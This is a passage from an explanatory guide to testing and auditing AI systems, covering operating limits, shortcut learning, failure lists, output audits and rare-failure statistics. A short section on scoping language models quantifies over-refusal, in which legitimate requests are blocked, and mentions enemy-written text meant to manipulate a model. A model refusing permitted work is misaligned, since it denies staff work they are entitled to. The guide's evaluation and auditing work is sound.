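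Labels can also mean different things in different datasets. Early in the pandemic, many groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that one popular dataset took most of its positive X-rays from scientific publications, which are more likely to show visible signs of the disease. Another relied on laboratory tests, and an infected person's X-ray can look normal. Doctors need to know who is infected when deciding whom to isolate, and how badly the lungs are affected when deciding who needs oxygen. The paper recommends labels that are more useful to doctors, such as a score for how much evidence of COVID-19 an X-ray shows.

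### Vary the conditions until performance breaks

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on. Snow, for example, changes what the pictures look like. If the enemy starts mounting launchers on civilian lorries, a picture of what looks like an ordinary lorry may now show a launcher. The mix of vehicles can also change, which is easy to overlook because each picture still looks familiar.

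Suppose the detector flags 95% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles. If one vehicle in six in the test footage is a launcher, 95% of the flags are correct. On a road where only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, the share of correct flags is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

The detector recognises vehicles as well as before, but about nine in ten of its flags are now wrong, which will mislead an analyst who has read "95%" and believes every flag.

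Operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the conditions and uses for which testers have shown that a system works. In its 2024 directive, the Ministry of Defence warns against expecting AI to be reliable outside these limits or free of errors inside them. Teams must define the operating context, explain it to risk owners and operators, and constrain the system so that its risks are easier to estimate. The constraints can concern place, time or function. For example, they might allow the detector to be used only in one region, from April to October, to choose which vehicles to examine.

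To find the limits, the team first sets the minimum performance the decision requires, before anyone sees a result. It then asks people who know the place and the equipment what could differ between the test and real use. For the detector, the differences would include the region, camera, season, hour and weather. For a medical model, they would include the patients' ages and the hospital's machines, and for a text model, they would include the language. Testers change one condition at a time, in steps, until performance falls below the minimum. If the detector passes in fog with 2 km of visibility and fails at 1 km, the limit should be 2 km, because nobody knows where between the two it starts to fail.

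The table gives invented results for the detector. Each tested row covers 100 launchers and 100 lorries with long loads. The team requires the detector to find at least 85 of the launchers and flag at most 10 of the lorries.

| Condition | Launchers found | Lorries wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, midday, clear | 94 | 2 | 96% | Yes |
| Summer, midday, haze | 90 | 4 | 93% | Yes |
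| Summer, dawn, clear | 93 | 31 | 81% | Only if another sensor confirms each flag |
| Summer, midday, fog | 40 | 2 | 69% | No |
| Winter, midday, snow | 96 | 58 | 69% | No |
| Winter, dawn, snow | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | No |

The detector is equally accurate in fog and snow, but it makes opposite errors. In fog it misses most launchers, so the absence of a flag is poor evidence that no launcher is there. In snow it finds nearly all of them but also flags most lorries, which makes a flag poor evidence of a launcher.

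As the last row shows, conditions combine. Four seasons, four times of day, five kinds of weather, five regions and three cameras make 1,200 combinations. At 200 vehicles each, the team would need 240,000 vehicles with known identities, and 200 may be too few. No team will test every combination, so the team should test those that are most likely or most dangerous and treat the rest as outside the system's limits.

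*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the usual American measure of military readiness misses this problem. On its scale of 1 to 9, a system can reach 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment. A model can pass such a demonstration in clear weather and fail in fog, or learn from desert footage and struggle in jungle. Browne and Bailey note that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions or test cases, which makes testing slower and more expensive. Testers can use simulation to fill in many rows of a table like the one above, but simulated fog resembles real fog only in the ways its programmer thought of, so they should repeat at least a few rows with real footage.

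The Ministry also requires teams to define and demonstrate how a system responds to inputs it wasn't designed for but can reasonably be expected to receive. For instance, the detector could withhold its score when a picture is too dark. The Ministry concedes that people are unlikely to identify every such input. An analyst therefore can't take the lack of a warning as proof that conditions are within the system's limits.

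### The X-ray models that recognised where a picture came from

Varying the conditions shows where a model fails but may not show why. A common cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't what people want it to detect. The COVID-19 models are a real and unusually well-documented example, unlike the made-up detector that relied on snow.

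Several published models appeared highly accurate. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious because the developers had taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. To reproduce this, they combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would separate positive from negative X-rays perfectly, so a network could score well by recognising the source and ignoring the lungs.

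DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on these X-rays and tested them on new X-rays from the same sources, then on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also did the reverse, training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the others. AUC was above 0.99 on X-rays from familiar sources but fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other when the sources were unfamiliar. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), or somewhat more.

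The drop alone didn't prove that the networks used shortcuts, so the researchers checked other explanations. Simpler models did no better on the unfamiliar pictures. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the difference in labels didn't explain it.

Heat maps then suggested that, besides the lungs, the networks were often using the edges of the picture, added arrows, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative one, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one in two. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect.

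Testing at another hospital would have shown that something was wrong, but it would not have identified the letters. It could also have missed other shortcuts completely, because some of them worked in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from either dataset, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front. Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients from front to back. A model that detected only the direction would do well at both but fail at a third hospital that X-rays everyone the same way. Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

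They also conclude that hospitals should not use such models until someone has applied explanation methods to them. But the strongest evidence about the letters came from editing pictures and comparing outputs. Some clues didn't require a model, because the average of all the pictures from each source showed differences in the letters and borders.

The heat maps were useful only because the researchers examined many of them. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that the problems become clear only across many images. DeGrave (2024) notes in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that groups developing COVID-19 models had published just one to three heat maps each. The researchers thought that hospitals had rarely or never used these models to treat patients.

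Investigators have found other shortcuts with simpler methods. DeGrave describes models for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Investigators discovered this by comparing groups of patients. A commercial skin cancer system responded to the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin, which investigators found by comparing its outputs before and after someone applied the ink.

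A team can also check its data for shortcuts before training its main model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a model can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the shortcut is present. These models found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. That is a good reason to involve doctors in collecting the data, though a clean result rules out only the shortcuts the team tested for.

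### List the failures with their signs and responses

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with the conditions that bring it on. To be useful during a shift, each entry in the list needs a trigger, a visible sign and a safe response. The detector's list might begin like this:

| Failure | Trigger | What the analyst sees | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe lorry labelled as a launcher | Low sun or snow | A high score on a vehicle with a long load | Hold the vehicle back until another sensor confirms it |
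| Launcher missed | Fog | An empty road | Report the road as "not checked", never as "clear" |
| Correct label on an old picture | Delay in the video feed | A time stamp more than ten minutes old | Ask for a new picture before passing anything on |
| Sudden change in error rate | New camera or camera settings | Possibly nothing | Stop using the detector until testers have checked the new set-up |

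Some failures have no visible sign. A doctor using one of the X-ray models would see a high score for COVID-19 whether it came from the lungs or from a letter in the corner of the image. The response to such a failure has to depend on its trigger, such as a hospital whose images the model hasn't been tested on, and somebody has to tell the doctor when the trigger is present. The response must also be something the person can do. "Use with caution" is too vague to act on. An analyst can follow "Hold back until another sensor confirms it" only when another sensor is available. If no other sensor flies at dawn, the analyst should not use the detector then.

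Failure-mode entries come from the failed rows of the condition table, from experiments with edited pictures, and from asking what could go wrong with the data. The Ministry requires a hazard analysis that includes data failures for any system that uses machine learning. Designers must remove or reduce the effects of reasonable failure modes where they can, and tell the risk owner about those that remain. The paragraph that requires this does not mention the operator, although the operator will face the failure on the screen.

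A list of known failures also applies to only one version of a model. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce different models from the same instructions. After retraining, a detector that had trouble with pipe lorries may have trouble with cranes instead. The team should therefore repeat the tests after each retraining and add to the list any failures found by monitoring the system in use.

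### Write it down for the operator

Organisations already have several standard documents for recording a system's purpose, limits and failure modes. One is the model card, a short description of a single model. The US state of Virginia requires one for each AI model its agencies develop, and Virginia ODGA's *AI Explainability Template* has boxes for the intended use, out-of-scope uses, the people affected and the human review required. It also has one box each for accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found). An agency could fill in every box correctly and still report only averages, which hide differences in the model's performance between conditions such as fog and snow.

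A system card covers the whole system in which a model works. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, propose one for AI that security agencies buy from outside suppliers. Ideally, the supplier and the agency fill it in together. It covers the mission, legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, and ethics. It is also the central record of evidence that the system meets its requirements, which trained reviewers then assess. The card suits a risk owner better than an analyst who has a few minutes to judge a vehicle.

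The UK Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook, published in 2026, includes model cards, data cards and system cards. In *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes the model cards as short documents on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, which teams keep up to date. Data cards and system cards supplement them because a model card alone doesn't give enough information about the risks or the setting. The system card is meant to be the "single source of truth" for system-level risks. On this description, the handbook's approach is clearly better than reporting only an accuracy figure, and the handbook also calls for users as well as technical staff to take part in testing.

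These documents mostly help people develop, review and approve systems. They tend to leave out what an operator needs during a shift: errors broken down by conditions the operator can see, the signs of each failure, what to do about it, and which combinations nobody has tested. A team could add a page like this for the analyst:

- Use version 14 to choose which vehicles to examine first. A flag is never enough to pass a vehicle on.
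- Use it from April to October, in clear weather or haze, with the two cameras listed below.
- At dawn, about three in ten lorries with long loads get a flag. Wait for another sensor.
- In fog, it misses more than half of all launchers. Report the road as not checked.
- Nobody has tested it on snow at dawn, on footage from other cameras or on vehicles under nets.
- If you see a failure that is not on this page, stop and call the engineer on duty.

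Everything on the page comes from the condition table and the failure list, so writing it takes little work once the team has done the tests. The operator should help write it, because an engineer may describe a trigger in terms of something that isn't visible on the screen.

### Language models without a single purpose

This method depends on a system having a purpose, and a general-purpose language model has no single one. In one morning, an officer might ask the same model to summarise a report, translate a message, draft an order and explain a point of law. Each task needs its own definition of an error, and performance may vary with the language, the subject, the length of the text and the wording of the request. A team can't list every operating condition, because the input can be any text, or every failure, because users can invent new tasks.

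When a system's limits are not stated, users have to check its output themselves. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This can work for a fact they can look up, but it works badly for a summary of 80 messages, because they would have to read all 80 to find out what the model omitted.

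A unit can restore a specific decision to test against by narrowing the permitted use. It might allow a model only to summarise the previous shift's messages, in English, so that the analyst can decide which to read first. Testers can then collect messages from old shifts, have experienced analysts mark the ones that mattered, and count how many of those the model leaves out. They can vary the number of messages, the amount of slang and the share of contradictory reports until the model leaves out too many important messages.

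A written rule doesn't stop people from asking the model other things, so developers also try to make models refuse requests outside their purpose. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this scoping and show that it is possible in three families of models. When they had varied examples of irrelevant requests, ordinary training on those examples worked best. When the examples were less varied, a method called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted requests, did quite well. Success therefore depends partly on how well developers anticipate what users will ask, although narrowing the model's purpose was supposed to remove that difficulty.

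Instructions alone are less dependable. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a specific role would accept requests within it and refuse others, and found every model it tested unreliable. Adding reminders to the prompt improved refusals substantially. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to test this for the model and role it plans to use.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. Suppose staff send 1,000 requests a day, 100 of them outside the permitted use, and the model refuses 90% of those but also 5% of the legitimate ones. Then 10 unwanted requests get through and 45 legitimate ones fail. Frustrated staff may start using another model that nobody has tested. A simple program around the model can prevent some of this by limiting what staff can request. If the analyst's screen offers only a button marked "summarise last shift", nobody can type a legal question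 into it.

Even perfect scoping would control only the subject of a request, not the quality of the answer. A model that refuses every legal question can still leave the one important message out of a summary. The permitted input is also open-ended, because a message may contain a new code word, a joke, or text an enemy wrote to manipulate the model. Testers can estimate how often the model fails on messages like those from past shifts, but they can't list all the ways it might fail on the next shift.

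The permitted uses should therefore be those where the user can catch or survive a failure they weren't warned about. If the analyst uses the summary only to decide which messages to read first, an omission delays an important message but doesn't hide it. If the analyst reads the summary instead of the messages, the same omission may go unnoticed.

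## Auditing outputs

The team compared the detector's flags with the truth and learned that, at dawn, it flags about three in ten lorries with long loads. A buyer can run an output audit like this even if the supplier reveals nothing about the system. But a careless audit can make a poor system look good, and auditors make most of the choices that matter before they run the system.

### Define the error

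People with the same data can disagree about what counts as an error. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk in both groups. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites the dispute as a warning that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has specified which criterion to use.

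Both claims can be true. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and police will rearrest 500 people in group A but only 200 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the people who will be rearrested, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| People who will not be arrested again | 500 | 800 |
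| Of these, wrongly flagged | 150 (30%) | 60 (7.5%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to get into trouble in both groups, so a judge can interpret a flag the same way in each. But among people who will stay out of trouble, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged. The auditors have to decide whether to assess how reliable a flag is for the judge or how likely a person is to be flagged wrongly, and more data won't settle that choice.

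An audit can miss a problem completely if it defines error badly. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an audit that checked only cost predictions would have rated the score well. But the score did badly at identifying sick people. At the level where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

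The developers had trained the model to predict cost as a stand-in for need. At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues worked this out by comparing the outputs with two labels, without having to examine the model's internals. They then trained their own models on the same data and found that Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, but 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

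The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. In a joint test, predicting health as well as cost removed 84% of the bias. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. The 2019 figures are for an old version of the score.

### Get the truth from an independent source

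The correct answers used to audit a system's outputs must come from a source the system could not influence. People who see the detector's boxes while labelling test footage will tend to agree with them, so they should label it without the boxes, preferably in pairs, with a third person to settle disagreements. Later reports from the ground are better still, because a decoy can fool everyone who labels the footage.

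Asking the same model several times is no substitute for comparing its answers with human coding. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one.

The coders may have been wrong about some of these. They filed an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the set-ups chose social welfare. Such mistakes and disagreements limit what an audit can measure. If labellers are wrong about 2% of pictures, even a perfect detector will seem to fail on about 2%.

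An organisation's decisions can keep it from learning whether they were right, as when a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment service, whose staff search for job candidates on a platform bought from an outside company. The service kept no record of the people the platform left out and did not systematically follow what happened to those it shortlisted. Galdón-Clavell could therefore compare how often different groups reached a shortlist, but could not tell whether the best candidates did.

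### Draw a large enough sample

Auditors should draw cases at random from the place where people will use the system. How many they need depends on the claim they want to support. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound. With 300 clean cases, auditors can say that the failure rate is below 1%, and with 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. If they find one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

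The strength of an audit depends on how many of its cases are independent. If 300 frames of video show only 12 different lorries, the auditors have something closer to 12 cases, and finding no errors supports only an upper bound of about 22% on the error rate.

When a test does contain failures, auditors can put a range around the failure rate:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The detector wrongly flagged 31 of 100 lorries at dawn. The analyst's page lists the rate as three in ten, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40% (the 95% confidence interval).

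Rare targets make sampling harder. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass and 1% are launchers. The detector flags 95% of the launchers (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other vehicles unflagged (its specificity).

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only about one flag in six is correct, because launchers are rare on this road. Auditors whose test set has a larger share of launchers need to recalculate this figure for the real road.

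Checking only the 590 flags cannot reveal missed launchers, which are all among the other 9,410 vehicles. If auditors check 500 of those at random, they will probably find no launchers. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.6% of the unflagged vehicles could still be launchers, or about 56. The detector's sensitivity could then be as low as 95/(95 + 56), or 63%.

A better plan is to use extra footage of known launchers, or to check more of the vehicles that scored just below the cut-off. Auditors who deliberately pick more of some cases have to weight the results to reflect how common each kind of case is. Yorke did this with the parliamentary questions. He took 60 from most topics so that rare topics weren't missed, and weighted each question to restore its topic's true share.

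Police trials of live face recognition have the same problem with misses. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology. That is a very low rate of false alarms, but nobody can tell how many wanted people the system missed without knowing how many walked past the cameras.

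### Fix the thresholds in advance

Before they see any results, auditors need to set the score at which the system raises an alarm and the performance it needs to pass. If they choose the alarm threshold afterwards, they will probably choose one that happened to do well on the test sample. The EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but Yorke notes that developers still make important choices about which metrics and thresholds to use.

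Auditors should also decide in advance which cases they may leave out. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A supplier who excludes "ambiguous" pictures from a test could get a similar improvement without changing the detector.

A single figure such as AUC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, so it may reveal little about the one in use. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a Latin American country's system for identifying children at risk. The reported performance figure gave no information about the threshold that triggered alerts. The auditors delivered their findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published them.

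In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. Wong and colleagues took 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and used clinical criteria to identify the 2,552 with sepsis. They counted an alert whenever the model's score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

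The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 12% of its alerts were right. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not been given antibiotics in time by their doctors, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. A different alert threshold could have caught more patients only by raising more false alarms, and it would not have changed the AUC.

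Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. That may be true, but then hospitals that had not tuned the model could not use Epic's figures to predict how well it would work. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. The 2021 results therefore don't measure the current version's performance, which each hospital has to test for itself.

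### Break the results down

A system's average accuracy can hide a group for which it hardly works. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited three commercial programs that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. The audit used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped the results by sex and skin colour. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had seen the results.

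| Company | Errors, all faces | Errors, lighter-skinned men | Errors, darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified the gender of 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the repeat test. This suggests that public criticism led the three companies named in the original audit to improve their products, though they also knew what kind of pictures the auditors would use. All these figures are now out of date. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender.

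Galdón-Clavell found the same pattern in Barcelona's records from 2017 to 2022. There was no statistically detectable difference between men and women overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men. American hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

No candidates aged 55 and over appeared in the records, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell could see this gap only by comparing the records with official labour statistics. In the audit of the child-risk system, children who were citizens got a high-risk label at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many foreign children had no national identity number, so their lower rate probably reflects too little data to recognise those in danger, rather than leniency towards migrants.

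Audits also give weaker evidence about small groups. Suppose a system passes 300 cases without a failure and a tenth of them come from one group. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1% overall but about 9.5% for that group, which supplied only 30 cases. To support a claim of "below 1%" for the group, auditors need 300 cases from it without a failure. They can get these by drawing 3,000 cases at random or by sampling the group deliberately. In Barcelona, non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at 0.295 times the rate of men, but there were only 285 entries for them, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

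Auditors who break results down in many ways may find differences that are due to chance. If they make 20 independent comparisons where no real differences exist, and accept a 5% risk of a false finding in each, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one false difference. They should name the most important comparisons in advance and check any unexpected differences on new cases.

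*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns against presenting an inconclusive audit as evidence that there is no problem. It also points out that a gap between groups can shrink while the system gets worse. If an update raises two groups' error rates from 4% and 12% to 14% and 15%, the gap falls from eight percentage points to one.

### Change one thing and compare

In a paired test, auditors run the same case twice and change only one attribute, for example by adding snow to a summer picture or changing the name on a job application. Economists used a similar method on human employers long before anyone used it to audit AI. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 invented CVs and found that CVs with names common among White Americans got about 50% more calls from employers than those with names common among Black Americans.

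Pairing makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose auditors run 200 pictures of lorries with and without snow:

| | Flagged without snow | Not flagged without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with snow | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged with snow | 2 | 178 |

The 188 lorries that got the same result twice provide no evidence about the effect of snow. Of the 12 that changed, 10 were flagged only with snow. If snow made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. If the 20 flags with snow and 12 without had come from two separate groups of 200 lorries, the evidence would have been much weaker. The lorries themselves would also have differed between the groups, so a gap at least that large would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

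Auditors can run a paired test without knowing the correct answer. For example, they can learn that snow changes the score even if they can't tell what is under a tarpaulin. But the test shows only whether the output depends on the attribute, so auditors still have to judge whether it should.

Auditors must also allow for a system that gives different answers to the same input. When Yorke ran an unchanged set-up of GPT-4o five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. If changing the names on a batch of letters changes 3% of a model's answers, that may just be the usual variation. Auditors should therefore run each version of the letters several times.

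The hardest part of testing a model by changing one detail is holding everything else fixed. If auditors change "female" to "male" on a form but leave in the name of a girls' school, the model can still respond to the school. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how much such stand-ins for sex and race affect each person's score. On a well-known set of American census records, the stand-ins raised men's scores by 7.49 points on average and lowered women's by 7.95. These averages match the direction of the overall gap between men and women, which is reassuring, but errors in individual estimates could cancel out. The test used public benchmark data, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a hiring system in use.

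### Failures too rare to find by testing

If a failure would be disastrous, even a rate of one in a million cases may be too high. By the 3/n rule, auditors would need three million independent cases without a failure to support a claim that the rate is lower than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out the implications for software that controls aircraft or nuclear plants.

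A typical requirement was a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running ten copies at once would wait 114,000 years on average for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell each time somebody removed a bug. For one program, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

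Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Running inputs quickly may not be enough for AI models, though, because they point out that checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. The detector could process three million pictures in a few days, but people would have to establish what was in all of them.

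*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made similar calculations for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the failure rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

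Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support a similar claim about them. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. In 2025 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, passed 100 million miles without a human driver, which was more than enough to compare injury rates but well short of 275 million. Developers also change their software during a test this long, so results from the early miles may not reflect how the current version drives.

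*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like RAND's rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is fair in general but hardly affects RAND's figures. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles with an exact formula, and their 8.8 billion miles is based on an expected 96 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to work well.

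A more important objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineers' mailing list, argues that developers already have reasons for confidence before a car reaches the road, and that safe driving adds to them. Suppose engineers are 90% sure from other evidence that a system is free of a certain fault. If the fault would cause a failure in one case in 1,000, then 3,000 cases without a failure reduce their doubt from 10% to about half a percent. If it would cause only one failure in a million, the same test leaves their doubt at almost exactly 10%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

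In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, also cautions against giving up on measurement. Ashmore shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A team should therefore work out which of its failures are common enough to measure. It can measure how often the detector falsely flags lorries, but no practical test would support a claim that an enemy will never find a paint pattern that hides a launcher.

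### An audit of police face search

A 2025 audit of facial recognition software used by police across Britain shows how much careful testing can reveal. Police search the Police National Database with a photograph of an unknown suspect, and the software returns the most similar faces from custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million pictures (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). Officers must review the results themselves and find other evidence before they act.

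For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested Cognitec's facial recognition software. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, so they knew who was in each picture. They added one picture of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture they had removed, so any match in the second set was false.

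| Match threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. At 0.80, it found almost everyone, but searches for Black women produced far more false matches. An audit at only one threshold would have missed one of these differences.

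The laboratory reports its uncertainty well. It gives the 2.7% figure a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.5 points. The standard error would be about 0.26 points if all 3,914 searches were independent, but they involve only 401 people. For Black women at 0.80, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 15%. The rate for White women seems to come from about one false match. These results support the claim that the software did much worse for Black women, but not that it did exactly 100 times worse.

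These percentages don't apply directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly good, but police often have a blurred picture from a security camera. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. If every stored picture added the same small, independent chance, the 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 would become about 94%. That assumption is crude, and the real figure is probably lower, but the test can't show how much lower.

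Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. The chiefs reversed the order the next month, returning to a threshold with more false matches, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that gave a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

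Many of the lost matches may have been false, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory's test lost only about 7% of the correct matches. But correct matches may score much lower when the photographs are poor, in which case the forces had a valid complaint. To find out, somebody would have to identify the people pictured in a sample of real searches.

The Home Office will not reveal the current threshold, but it says that the software, as police use it, finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

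The findings took more than a year to reach the public. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it called the delay disappointing. Cognitec said that later versions of its software were more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, but police were using the version the laboratory tested. The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and reports that the laboratory found settings at which this software was accurate and had no significant differences between groups. "No significant differences" means that the test detected none, and a small test can miss real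 differences, so the size of the test also matters.

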